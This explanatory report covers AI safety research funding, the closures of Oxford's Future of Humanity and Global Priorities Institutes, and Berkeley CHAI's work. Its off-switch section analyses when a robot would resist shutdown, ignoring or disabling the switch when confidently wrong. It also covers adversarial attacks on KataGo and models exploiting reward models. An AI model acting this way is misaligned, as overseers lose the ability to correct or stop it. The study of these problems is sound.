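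Stan argues that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth. A donor who holds a company's shares would lose money if researchers found a serious flaw in its models and investors took notice. Most donors wouldn't try to suppress such a finding, and a university would probably resist if they did. The more ordinary danger is that, in a crash, companies might cut their own safety teams just as donors had less to give to universities.

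Donors can avoid much of this by selling their shares before they give. An endowment would help more, because it would remove the need for renewal. If the university spent 4 percent of it each year, a $60 million endowment would provide about as much annual income as CHAI's 2021 renewal. That is twice Binghamton's founding gift, but it is no longer an unrealistic amount for a donor in this field.

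Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has promised British safety researchers $50 million worth of computing power a year for five years, according to *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026). The recipients include Imperial College London and a research lab founded by Imperial, Oxford and University College London. Each year's donation is worth about 58 times what Jacob Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley gets annually for computing.

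Nvidia's gift of computing could be more useful than a typical cash gift for experiments on large models, but researchers have to access it through Nvidia's British partners and can't use it to pay a postdoc. Nvidia also earns its money from the growth of AI, so it has a clear interest in whether governments slow that growth. There is no evidence that it has tried to influence the research. The risk is that groups will plan their work around a supply of computing that only an AI company can afford to continue.

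Government money is the best counterweight, because it doesn't depend directly on the price of AI shares. New York's $25 million is already almost half of the founding money at Binghamton. Government funding has its own problems, such as elections, slow applications and grants tied to particular projects. A center like CHAI would be safest with public grants for specific research, plus an endowment or several unrelated donors to pay for the people and ideas that don't fit into a grant.

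## How two Oxford institutes closed

A university center can close while donors are still willing to pay for it. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford shut on April 16, 2024, with a large part of its biggest grant unspent. Its host, the Faculty of Philosophy, had stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, and FHI shrank because it could not replace people who left. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), in the same faculty and building, closed in July 2025. Its leaders gave no reason when they announced the closure.

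### How FHI grew

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, including the risk of extinction. James Martin, a computing entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million in all, paid for the first three years. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a final report by one of the institute's first researchers, describes how this "three-year project" lasted 19 years.

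Martin's school at Oxford extended FHI's funding several times, but in the early years FHI could pay only three researchers besides Bostrom. To cover costs, they took on work they thought less important, such as an EU project on the ethics of human enhancement. Later the insurer Amlin funded them to study how shared risk models could mislead the whole insurance industry. Much more money arrived after 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about the dangers of AI that surpasses people.

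| Period | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Martin's school | £1.3 million |
| 2012–2014 | Martin's school, for work on future technology | £1.2 million |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin | £0.9 million |
| Before 2016 | Private donors | £0.76 million |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million |
| After 2014 | European Research Council | €2 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million |
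| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |

The 2018 grant was worth more than three times the first four rows combined, which total about £4.2 million. It came from what was then the largest donation in the faculty's history. FHI started a two-year program for young researchers and grew to around 40 staff just before the pandemic. They worked on biosecurity, AI policy and ethics, and a few did technical alignment research. One of the alignment researchers, Jan Leike, later helped develop the now standard method of training language models on human feedback.

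### The quarrel with the faculty

Bostrom wanted to hire quickly, from any discipline, and to change topics whenever a more important one came up. He complained to the journalist Tom Ough that the faculty was used to replacing a teacher of ancient philosophy when the last one retired. FHI's staff joked about a unit of administrative work called "the Oxford," equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it.

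The faculty had complaints too. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that FHI's staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and traveled without risk assessments. They also bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept paying the monthly bill. These problems were small, but they seem to have added up. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator who helped start Cambridge's center on existential risk, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative."

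Ough also writes that FHI had become larger than the faculty. That looks wrong. *Senior Research Fellow in Philosophy*, a 2021 job advertisement from the Global Priorities Institute, gives the faculty more than 150 academic members, about 60 of them in permanent posts. But FHI did employ many more non-philosophers than philosophers, so the faculty must have found much of FHI's work hard to judge. Several former staff told Ough that relations got worse after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. The chair declined to be interviewed.

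In late 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, though it sometimes allowed exceptions after negotiation. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which staff told Ough was badly received. Open Philanthropy had little to offer or withhold, because the faculty had already told FHI to stop raising money. A large donor's influence usually depends on the university wanting its next gift.

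Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up the program for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The letter eventually reached the faculty, to the dismay of FHI's staff. Bostrom thinks it set the institute back administratively by about a year.

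By June 2022 FHI had no more staff than in 2017. Tanya Singh, a senior operations manager who sometimes worked 22-hour days, left that month. The faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

### Why a freeze is fatal

FHI hired researchers on contracts of two or three years. Sandberg defends the practice because firing people at Oxford is close to impossible, so short contracts let the institute take a chance on someone unusual. Only about 30 percent of hires got an offer to stay after their first contract. Short contracts work as long as the institute can replace the others.

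Suppose a center has 40 people on contracts averaging two and a half years, with the end dates spread evenly. Sixteen contracts, or 40 percent, end each year. If the center extends 30 percent of those, about 11 people leave, or 28 percent of the staff. Normally it would hire 11 more. If it can't hire anyone, then after *t* years it has:

staff = 40 × 0.72ᵗ

That is about 29 people after one year, 21 after two and 15 after three, even if nobody quits early. FHI's real numbers would have differed, because people who have already won one extension are probably more likely to get another, while some will leave early when they see the place shrinking. If the host then refuses all renewals, as Oxford's philosophers eventually did, everyone who remains will be gone within the length of one contract. A department of tenured professors under the same freeze would lose only the few who retired or moved.

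A donor can't solve this by offering more money, because the university has to accept the gift and sign the contracts. Jan Kulveit, who led a COVID-19 forecasting project at FHI, was offered philanthropic money to extend the forecasts worldwide. The work needed outside software engineers, and the university's procedures made the grant too difficult to accept, so the expansion never happened. BERI does this kind of hiring for CHAI.

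The short contracts may also help explain why the faculty wanted a freeze. Sixteen contracts ending each year means 16 decisions about whether to extend or advertise, followed by interviews and paperwork for any new hires. The faculty's 60 permanent staff would create about two vacancies a year if each stayed for 30 years. The faculty had temporary staff too, but FHI must have made an unusual amount of work for a philosophy department's office.

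### The email and the closure

In January 2023 an email that Bostrom had sent to a mailing list in 1996, aged 23, damaged what was left of FHI's standing. In it he asserted that Black people were less intelligent than white people, added that he liked the sentence's bluntness, and used a racial slur to describe how other people would hear it. Émile P. Torres, a critic of Bostrom's ideas, had found the email, and Bostrom published it himself with an apology when he learned that it was about to come out.

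In the apology, Bostrom repudiated the email and said that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care sometimes led to differences in cognitive ability. He said that whether genes also contributed was outside his expertise. The apology satisfied few of his critics. Bostrom's work had helped inspire longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority, and Torres and others took the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind it.

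Oxford suspended Bostrom during an investigation and barred him from contacting his colleagues. Ough was told that the university also refused to discuss FHI's future with the remaining staff, saying that was a matter for the director. In August 2023 the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere, and he went back to work.

To save the institute, senior staff had considered giving its management to a chief executive, moving to one of Oxford's colleges or to the physics faculty, and leaving the university altogether. Some suspected the philosophy faculty of sabotaging the move to physics, though Ough gives no evidence beyond the suspicion. Senior staff were reluctant to give up the Oxford name. In a 2018 poem, Bostrom described scholarly gowns that hid the researchers' superhero costumes and protected them from ridicule, and that protection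 was a real benefit to people who worked on subjects like human extinction.

The faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, according to the closing statement on the Future of Humanity Institute's website. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at the institute, found out in March 2024 that it was closing, when an IT worker told him he would have to return his computer.

### Whose fault was it?

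Sandberg blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy," but he also faults FHI for putting too little effort into university politics, misjudging several times how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and keeping its informal structure for too long as it grew. These admissions are credible because Sandberg had reason to protect the institute's reputation, and because Cotton-Barratt and Ó hÉigeartaigh made similar criticisms.

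Bostrom put more of the blame on the university. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, quoted him on the "pressure to conform." On his own website he was calmer, writing that this kind of research now had much broader support and that FHI had "basically served out its purpose." The forum user barkbellowroar noted the passage in *barkbellowroar's quick takes* before the closure was public. Bostrom's point is a good reason not to mourn FHI too much, but it can't fully explain the closure, because FHI's senior staff had been trying to rescue the institute. Bostrom told Ough he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

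Oxford has said very little about the closure. In its public statement, it said that it regularly considers how best to organize research, that it had decided to close FHI after doing so, and that it recognized the institute's contribution. According to Bostrom, whom Oxford has not contradicted, the university told him that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI and that the email had nothing to do with the decision.

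Much of the press focused less on administration. *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher* tied FHI to Musk, who had given it £1 million, and to "Silicon Valley-endorsed ideas" such as effective altruism. The online discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday* included some sympathy for Oxford. One commenter argued that FHI had blurred the line between research and activism, citing a paper that proposed a new national institute for biological security. A philosophy faculty could reasonably wonder why it was hosting such work, but Oxford has never publicly given that as a reason for closing FHI.

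The freeze began more than two years before the email surfaced, so the email cannot have caused it. The collapse of FTX, whose founder had courted FHI's staff, came in late 2022, which was also too late to be the cause. Another commenter in the same discussion, who had been consulted before the email came out for a review of FHI's position in Oxford, described relations as already highly dysfunctional. The scandal could still have affected the final decision, because it gave other parts of the university a reason not to take FHI in.

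*The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)* pointed out that the faculty had not published its reasons for the freeze when FHI closed. No explanation seems to have appeared since. The faculty may have objected to the paperwork, Bostrom's management, the research or something unknown to outsiders. Sandberg says the faculty ordered the freeze, but Ough says the university did. Most of the detail comes from FHI's side, and the magazine that published Ough's article receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest donor.

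### The Global Priorities Institute

GPI, which studied how to do the most good with limited resources, shared a building and a major funder with FHI. It could still recruit during FHI's freeze, and in 2021 it advertised a four-year research post in philosophy. This makes it harder to believe that Oxford's philosophers simply disliked this kind of center.

The difference probably lay partly in how the two institutes worked. GPI's founding director, Hilary Greaves, was an Oxford philosopher, and the 2021 advertisement was for candidates with an excellent record in peer-reviewed journals. FHI put much less weight on journals and credentials. Ough describes GPI as "less zany" and easier for other academics to understand. GPI closed 15 months after FHI.

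The Global Priorities Institute opened in January 2018 with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors, according to EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*. The donors were presumably Luke Ding and Shamil Chandaria, whom the University of Oxford thanks alongside Open Philanthropy in *Global Priorities Institute opens at Oxford*.

| Open Philanthropy award | Amount | Paid through |
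|---|---|---|
| First award | £2.41 million over five years | Americans for Oxford |
| 2021 | £2.39 million over four years | University of Oxford |
| February 2023 | £2.07 million | Effective Ventures |
| After February 2023 | £2.40 million in two grants | Effective Ventures and Oxford |

These awards total about £9.3 million, and Open Philanthropy gave more in April 2020 and August 2022. The figure for the first award comes from Longterm Wiki's *Global Priorities Institute*. Open Philanthropy explained that GPI planned to use that award to hire three early-career fellows without tenure and two operations staff, and to rent a larger office. In its 2021 advertisement, GPI welcomed fellows who might stay only a year or two before taking a faculty job elsewhere.

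Open Philanthropy sent its 2021 award through the university for general support. Its February 2023 grant, for operational costs, went through Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism organizations. Open Philanthropy used both routes for the last two grants, which were also for operational costs. Paying a charity may have spared GPI some university procedures, though the funder doesn't give this as its reason. This arrangement also exposed GPI to the charity's troubles. Effective Ventures had taken donations from FTX's foundation, and the accounts barkbellowroar summarized mention an investigation by the charity regulator.

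On its closing page, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) lists seven years of papers, 20 workshops and 14 placements for the young economists it trained, but gives no reason for closing. The four-year award from 2021 would have run out in 2025, and a four-year contract advertised in 2021 would have ended soon afterward. So GPI may have closed because its money and contracts were ending at about the same time. But Open Philanthropy had made other grants since 2021, and it has not said publicly that it refused another.

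GPI was also losing its director. Greaves had handed over to the economist Eva Vivalt. *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* explains that Vivalt took leave from the University of Toronto to run GPI and planned to go back in the fall to teach. About two years later Vivalt resigned for personal reasons, and the philosopher Adam Bales was to become acting director. Vivalt said around then that funding had become harder to get, but also that GPI depended less on Open Philanthropy than the public list of grants suggested. Any of these things might have led to the closure, or GPI's leaders might have decided that other universities could now carry on the work. There is no sign that GPI faced a hiring freeze like FHI's.

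### What survived

FHI's largest team left before the institute closed. Allan Dafoe, a specialist in the politics of AI, had joined in 2017 to start a program on AI governance, which studies the rules and institutions needed to manage the technology. In 2021 the team left Oxford and became an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's restrictions and has done very well since, though this is only FHI's account.

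The governance team left within about a year of the freeze, while it still had enough people to start an organization. The colleagues who stayed kept the Oxford name for three more years but lost most of their ability to hire. Leaving early looks like the better choice in hindsight, at least for a large team that could expect to raise its own money because governments and donors suddenly cared about its subject. A philosopher studying the distant future might not have found another employer so easily.

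Toby Ord, one of FHI's best-known philosophers, stayed in Oxford to work on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, which was created with James Martin's money. Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on AI safety at FHI since 2011, co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI. Sandberg joined a new center for long-term futures research. Bostrom resigned from Oxford after the closure and now calls himself principal researcher of the Macrostrategy Research Initiative.

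Most of FHI's subjects are now studied elsewhere, but its particular mix of people did not stay together. One former member told Sandberg that copying the organizational structure would not bring the institute back, because it had depended on a few rare people and the culture they shared. If that is right, a donor who wants another FHI can't get one just by paying another university to start it.

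### How CHAI could end

A center can close because its host withdraws, because its funder does, or because its director leaves and nobody suitable takes over. FHI's host withdrew. CHAI faces much less risk of this because its professors are mostly computer scientists with jobs in ordinary departments, and Stuart Russell used to chair his department. FHI was full of non-philosophers in a philosophy faculty, and its director spent little time dealing with the people who ran the faculty.

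A freeze at Berkeley would also do less damage. CHAI would gradually lose its postdocs, scientists and engineers, whose contracts end much as those of FHI's staff did. But its professors would keep their posts, and its doctoral students would still be enrolled in their departments. BERI could hire some of the technical staff if the university let them keep working with the center. The loss would be serious, but much of the research would continue.

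Losing its funder is a more immediate danger for CHAI. Unlike FHI, CHAI is free to spend its money, but it may not have any, since no new core award has been announced since the last one ended. If the money stopped, its professors could return to project grants to support their own students, and the center might shrink to a website and a shared seminar without ever formally closing.

Russell's departure is less urgent but harder to avoid. He was born in 1962. Oxford's policy in 2021 normally required academics to retire before their 69th birthday, but American universities can't force tenured professors to retire because of their age. Russell could therefore run CHAI well into his seventies if he wanted to and stayed healthy. He could also retire much sooner, or give up the directorship and remain a professor.

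GPI showed that a center can survive its founder's departure, at least for a while. It also showed that a director borrowed from another university may leave, because they have a job to go back to. CHAI has few tenured candidates at Berkeley to lead it, and a new director would have to win over the donor as well as the university.

CHAI could lose its director and its main funder in the same year if Russell retired just as a gift ran out. Handing over early in a five-year gift would give his successor several years to build a record before asking for more money. The safest plan would be for another tenured professor to become co-director well before Russell left, so that the funder could judge that person's work first.

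## What Berkeley's center produced

Under its director, Stuart Russell, CHAI has built its research program largely around the assistance game, a mathematical model in which a machine tries to satisfy human preferences that it does not fully know. CHAI's researchers have used it to work out when a machine would let people switch it off, and in 2025 they got it working in a fairly complicated video game. There is no public sign that any leading AI company trains its language models this way. The center has had clearer success with experiments that exposed weaknesses in strong AI systems, and with its students, many of whom now work on AI safety elsewhere.

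### The assistance game

Open Philanthropy's gift paid for developing the assistance game, an idea slightly older than the center. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, described it in June 2016, two months before Open Philanthropy made its first award. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and the project had money from DARPA and the Future of Life Institute, among others. Another team had published a similar model in 2014.

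The starting point was inverse reinforcement learning, or inferring people's goals by watching them. This approach has two problems. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself. Giving the robot the permanent goal of helping the person easily fixes this. The harder problem is that watching an expert is often a poor way to learn. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long.

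An assistance game therefore has two players, a human and a robot, who act together and share one reward. Formally, it consists of:

- a set of states *s* that the world can be in
- a set of actions *h* for the human and a set of actions *r* for the robot
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a reward R(s, h, r; θ), where θ stands for the human's preferences
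- a starting distribution over *s* and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less

The human knows θ, but the robot knows only how likely each value of θ is. At each step *t*, both players see the state, choose an action and receive the same reward. The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total:

value = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, hₜ, rₜ; θ) ]

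The robot learns and the human teaches because both earn more reward when the robot has a better estimate of θ. This formula doesn't explicitly require either behavior.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave a small example in which a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

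Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so an efficient human would make two staples. But the robot would infer that the human likes staples and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 at the start and gains 4.1 later. The same reasoning applies whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

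A person who knows that a robot is watching should sometimes do the task less efficiently in order to teach it, and a robot that assumes efficient behavior will misread their preferences. The researchers tested this in a simulated navigation task with 500 random sets of preferences, and the robot estimated those preferences more accurately from demonstrations designed to teach than from efficient ones. The "human" was a computer program, so the test confirmed the mathematics but did not show how people behave.

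The best strategies in an assistance game are hard to compute. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the problem is easier than most games with hidden information, because only the human's preferences are hidden. It reduces to a planning problem for a single agent, and the robot's current estimate of θ summarizes everything it needs from the past. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made the calculation exponentially easier and removed the requirement that the human be perfectly rational. Even so, researchers could solve only fairly small games. The original theory also lets the human and robot agree on their strategies in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admitted was infeasible with real people.

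### Would the machine let people switch it off?

Even without a survival instinct, a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examined whether making the machine uncertain about its goal would remove this incentive.

In their game, a robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. Switching off is worth 0. Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Then:

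acting at once = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

A perfectly rational human who knows what the action is worth will allow it if it is good and press the switch if it is bad:

deferring = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The robot does better by leaving the switch alone, because the human's decision contains information that the robot lacks. If a coin flip decided whether the robot could proceed, it would provide no such information, and waiting would be worth only 3.5.

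Real people make mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad:

deferring = 0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × (−20) × e = 9 − 11e

This falls below 7 once *e* exceeds 2/11, or about 18 percent. Above that value, the robot serves the human better by ignoring the switch. Ignoring it is sometimes right, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler alone to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

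In the model, the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which helps the case for deferring to them. If the human wrongly blocked the good action 12 percent of the time but allowed the bad one only 2 percent, deferring would still be worth about 7.9.

The robot's confidence matters as much as the human's reliability. The table keeps the same payoffs and the single error rate *e*, and varies only the probability the robot assigns to the action being good.

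| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring | Acting is better once *e* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 − 13e | 46% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10e | 0% |

A robot that is certain of an action's value won't defer to anyone who ever makes mistakes. This does no harm if the robot is right. But if the action is really worth −20 and a person reaches for the off switch, the robot treats this as human error and goes ahead.

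Russell conceded this weakness in CHAI's 2020 progress report. If a machine starts with bad assumptions and comes to believe, wrongly, that it knows human preferences perfectly, it can still resist shutdown. The report describes the paper as having "taken a bite out of" the problem, which seems about right. The theory gives the least protection when a machine is confidently wrong, which is when people most need an off switch. More evidence won't always help, since a machine that starts by giving the truth a probability of zero can never learn it.

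Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. The researchers found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. They also acknowledged that the human at the switch is the robot's only source of information in the game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

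Later work has not changed the basic result. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a human who communicates preferences to a robot, which estimates them with machine learning. The robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational. If the human is fallible, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and some amounts of uncertainty may not be enough.

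### Beating superhuman Go programs

CHAI's best-known experiments, which have little to do with assistance games, tested whether AI systems that perform very well on average also perform well against an opponent looking for their weaknesses.

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student at CHAI, and several colleagues studied simulated robots that had learned games such as sumo wrestling and soccer penalty shootouts. The robots had trained against older versions of their opponents for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. The researchers froze one robot's strategy and trained a new opponent only to beat it. The opponent could affect its victim only by moving its own body. Some of the opponents trained this way made their victims fail while appearing to move almost at random.

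Simulated wrestlers aren't very capable, so more capable systems might not have had this weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human.

The researchers' first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without looking ahead, and training it took 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The attack relied on the scoring rules used for computer Go, so a Go player might call it a technicality. The researchers therefore stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a new attacker.

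The new attacker lured KataGo into letting it capture a large ring of stones. It won all 1,048 test games against the modified KataGo playing without look-ahead, and the researchers estimated that it would win more than 97 percent of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. Even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the attacker won 72 percent of the time. Training the attacker took less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

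Amateurs easily beat the attacker at Go, but it beats a program that beats professionals. It wins only by exploiting a particular blind spot in that program. Human experts who studied its games could exploit the same blind spot in several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

The blind spot has been hard to remove. KataGo's developer added examples of the attacks to its training, but new versions of the ring attack still worked. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), one attacker won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo, and another won 56 percent against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used a lot of look-ahead. These rates are lower than the original ones, so the extra training helped, but it did not make KataGo secure.

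This is probably the strongest experimental result associated with CHAI, because anyone can replay the games and people can carry out the attack themselves. However, the attackers had a large advantage because they could run KataGo's network on any position they liked during training. CHAI also shares the credit, since five of the eleven authors gave a Berkeley affiliation, while others were at MIT or FAR.AI, the safety research organization that Gleave founded.

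The KataGo result matters for alignment because companies often train one model to earn high scores from another that stands in for human judgment. The first model could find weaknesses in the second, much as the Go attacker did.

### Working with people, from Overcooked to Minecraft

CHAI researchers also ran experiments on cooperation. An AI system can become very good at a team game by playing with copies of itself, but people don't play like those copies. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) tested this with a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which players prepare meals together in a shared kitchen.

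Researchers at the center trained some agents to play a game with copies of themselves or with other agents. They also recorded people playing, built a simple model that imitated them, and trained other agents to play with that model. The agents trained without human data did very well with their own kind, but when paired with the human model, they did much worse than the agents trained to play with it. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. The agents trained with the human model did better mainly because they adapted to what their partner was doing.

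These experiments showed that a useful assistant needs a realistic model of people, but the games were still small. Earlier studies of assistance games had considered fewer than 20 possible goals, while *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

Their game takes place in a version of Minecraft, where players build things out of blocks. A person builds a particular house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 spaces, with help from an assistant that can't see the plan. Both players gain a point for each correct change to the blocks and lose one for each wrong change. The assistant can dig a foundation without knowing much about the house, but it has to watch the person closely to help with the decorations.

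A standard reinforcement learning method did badly. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to do almost nothing. Even after the researchers adjusted the method, the assistant built only about 7 percent of the house.

AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go. At each step, a neural network estimates which block the person wants in each space and what the person will do next. The program then uses these predictions to simulate possible moves and choose one. In tests with a simulated person, it built 27 percent of the house and cut the person's block changes from 200 to 158.

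The researchers also needed a good simulated person to train the assistant with. They recorded five people over 18 building sessions and tried eight models of human behavior. Models that planned perfectly built houses too fast and predicted people's actions poorly. Models that only imitated people predicted them well but built too slowly, because small errors added up. The best approach combined imitation with planning.

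Finally, the researchers tested the assistant with real people. Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice build, they worked alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, in random order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer block changes with AssistanceZero than when building alone. Several were impressed that AssistanceZero removed the remaining wrong blocks after they had removed one or two.

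This is good evidence that assistance games can work well on more than toy problems, but weaker evidence that they beat the way companies train assistants. The imitating assistant learned from a large amount of simulated building but only nine sessions with an expert helper. The researchers also didn't compare AssistanceZero with the full method used for language models, because that method relies on rating one response at a time, and it is hard to tell whether a single action, such as a step to the left, was helpful.

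AssistanceZero is easier to credit to the center than the Go attack, because all eight authors were at Berkeley and an Open Philanthropy grant to CHAI supported the work.

### Do companies train language models this way?

Laidlaw and colleagues described reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and its variants as the dominant approach in 2025, and discussed assistance games for language models only as future work.

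In RLHF, people rank several answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings. The company then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher predicted scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the rankings without a reward model. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists the standard choices as DPO and a method that compares groups of answers to the same prompt.

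More recent overviews describe a similar set of methods. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) covers RLHF, DPO, and training on answers that a computer can check. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) traces the path from RLHF to Constitutional AI, in which a model helps judge answers against written principles. Companies don't publish everything about their training, so one may have tried assistance games privately.

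RLHF and assistance games both treat human behavior as evidence of what people want. The main difference is that RLHF rewards a model for answers people rate highly, even if the raters misunderstood the answer or missed a mistake, while an assistance game bases the reward on what the person actually wants. The assistant in the game also starts out uncertain about what that is, so it has a reason to ask questions.

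Laidlaw and colleagues suggested how this could work for chatbots. Each message would count as an action, and the hidden preferences would be a written description of a task. One language model would play a person who wants the task done, and another would read the description and judge whether the assistant had succeeded. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests, some hidden from the simulated person. The assistant would then have a reason to fix bugs that the person hadn't noticed.

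This sounds feasible, and companies already use automatic tests to train models to write code. But the language model acting as judge could have blind spots too. The researchers claimed only that there would be less incentive to deceive, and the Go results are a good reason for that caution.

Nine years after the original paper, CHAI had a working demonstration in a video game and a plan for language models. Russell wrote in 2020 that most AI researchers were unlikely to abandon the standard approach until someone showed that the new one worked in practice. Companies have so far had little reason to switch, because RLHF and similar methods produced commercially successful products first.

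### Where the students went

Readers can check CHAI's technical papers, but nearly all the public evidence about its wider influence comes from the center itself. Most of the numbers below about workshops, audiences and policy meetings come from its reports for 2020, 2022 and 2023. In August 2026 the progress report on its website was still dated May 31, 2023, so much less information is available about the last three years.

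The center's list of alumni includes 15 former doctoral students. Three are professors, five work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta, and five work at nonprofits concerned with AI safety. The other two went to a self-driving car company and a startup. These are some of the best known:

| Former student | Years as a doctoral student | Job listed by CHAI in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | 2013–2020 | Assistant professor, MIT |
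| Rohin Shah | 2014–2020 | Research scientist, Google DeepMind |
| Adam Gleave | 2017–2023 | Founder, FAR.AI |
| Jaime Fernández Fisac | 2013–2018 | Assistant professor, Princeton |
| Dorsa Sadigh | 2012–2017 | Assistant professor, Stanford |
| Dan Hendrycks | 2018–2022 | Director, Center for AI Safety |
| Michael Dennis | 2016–2023 | Researcher, Google DeepMind |
| Sam Toyer | 2018–2024 | Model safety team, OpenAI |
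| Smitha Milli | 2017–2022 | Research scientist, Meta |
| Lawrence Chan | Until 2023 | Technical staff, METR |

This list, like CHAI's list of current members, may be partly out of date. It also leaves out Andrea Bajcsy, who finished a doctorate at CHAI and became a professor at Carnegie Mellon.

Even so, this is an impressive group for a center of CHAI's size. If CHAI's main purpose was to build a field, these careers may matter more than any of its theorems. As far as Russell knew in 2020, Hadfield-Menell was the first person a major university had hired as a professor after a job talk about misaligned AI and the assistance game. Professors like him can teach alignment to students outside Berkeley.

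It is harder to say how many of these careers CHAI made possible. Hadfield-Menell, Shah, Fisac and Sadigh all started their doctorates before the center opened. Sadigh came from another professor's lab and finished about a year after CHAI began. Berkeley's computer science students also tend to get good jobs anyway.

Shah's case is better evidence. He started out studying how computers can write programs. He was already convinced that AI safety was important when he joined CHAI in his fourth year, and the center gave him somewhere at Berkeley to work on it. Fisac became interested after taking a course on human-compatible AI that Russell and Anca Dragan taught in spring 2016, a few months before the first gift, and a department group could have offered the same course.

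Credit for Hendrycks's research can be difficult to divide. CHAI's 2022 report includes his paper *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, which introduced an exam covering dozens of subjects. AI companies used the exam for years to compare their models, and the paper may be the most widely used work on any of CHAI's publication lists. But his co-authors included the Berkeley professors Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt, neither of whom is on CHAI's core faculty, and the exam measures what models know rather than how safe they are.

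CHAI also takes interns, and its doctoral students help choose and supervise them. The students said this improved their management skills and moved their own research forward. The reports don't include the number of interns or their later careers, so it's hard to judge how many stayed in the field.
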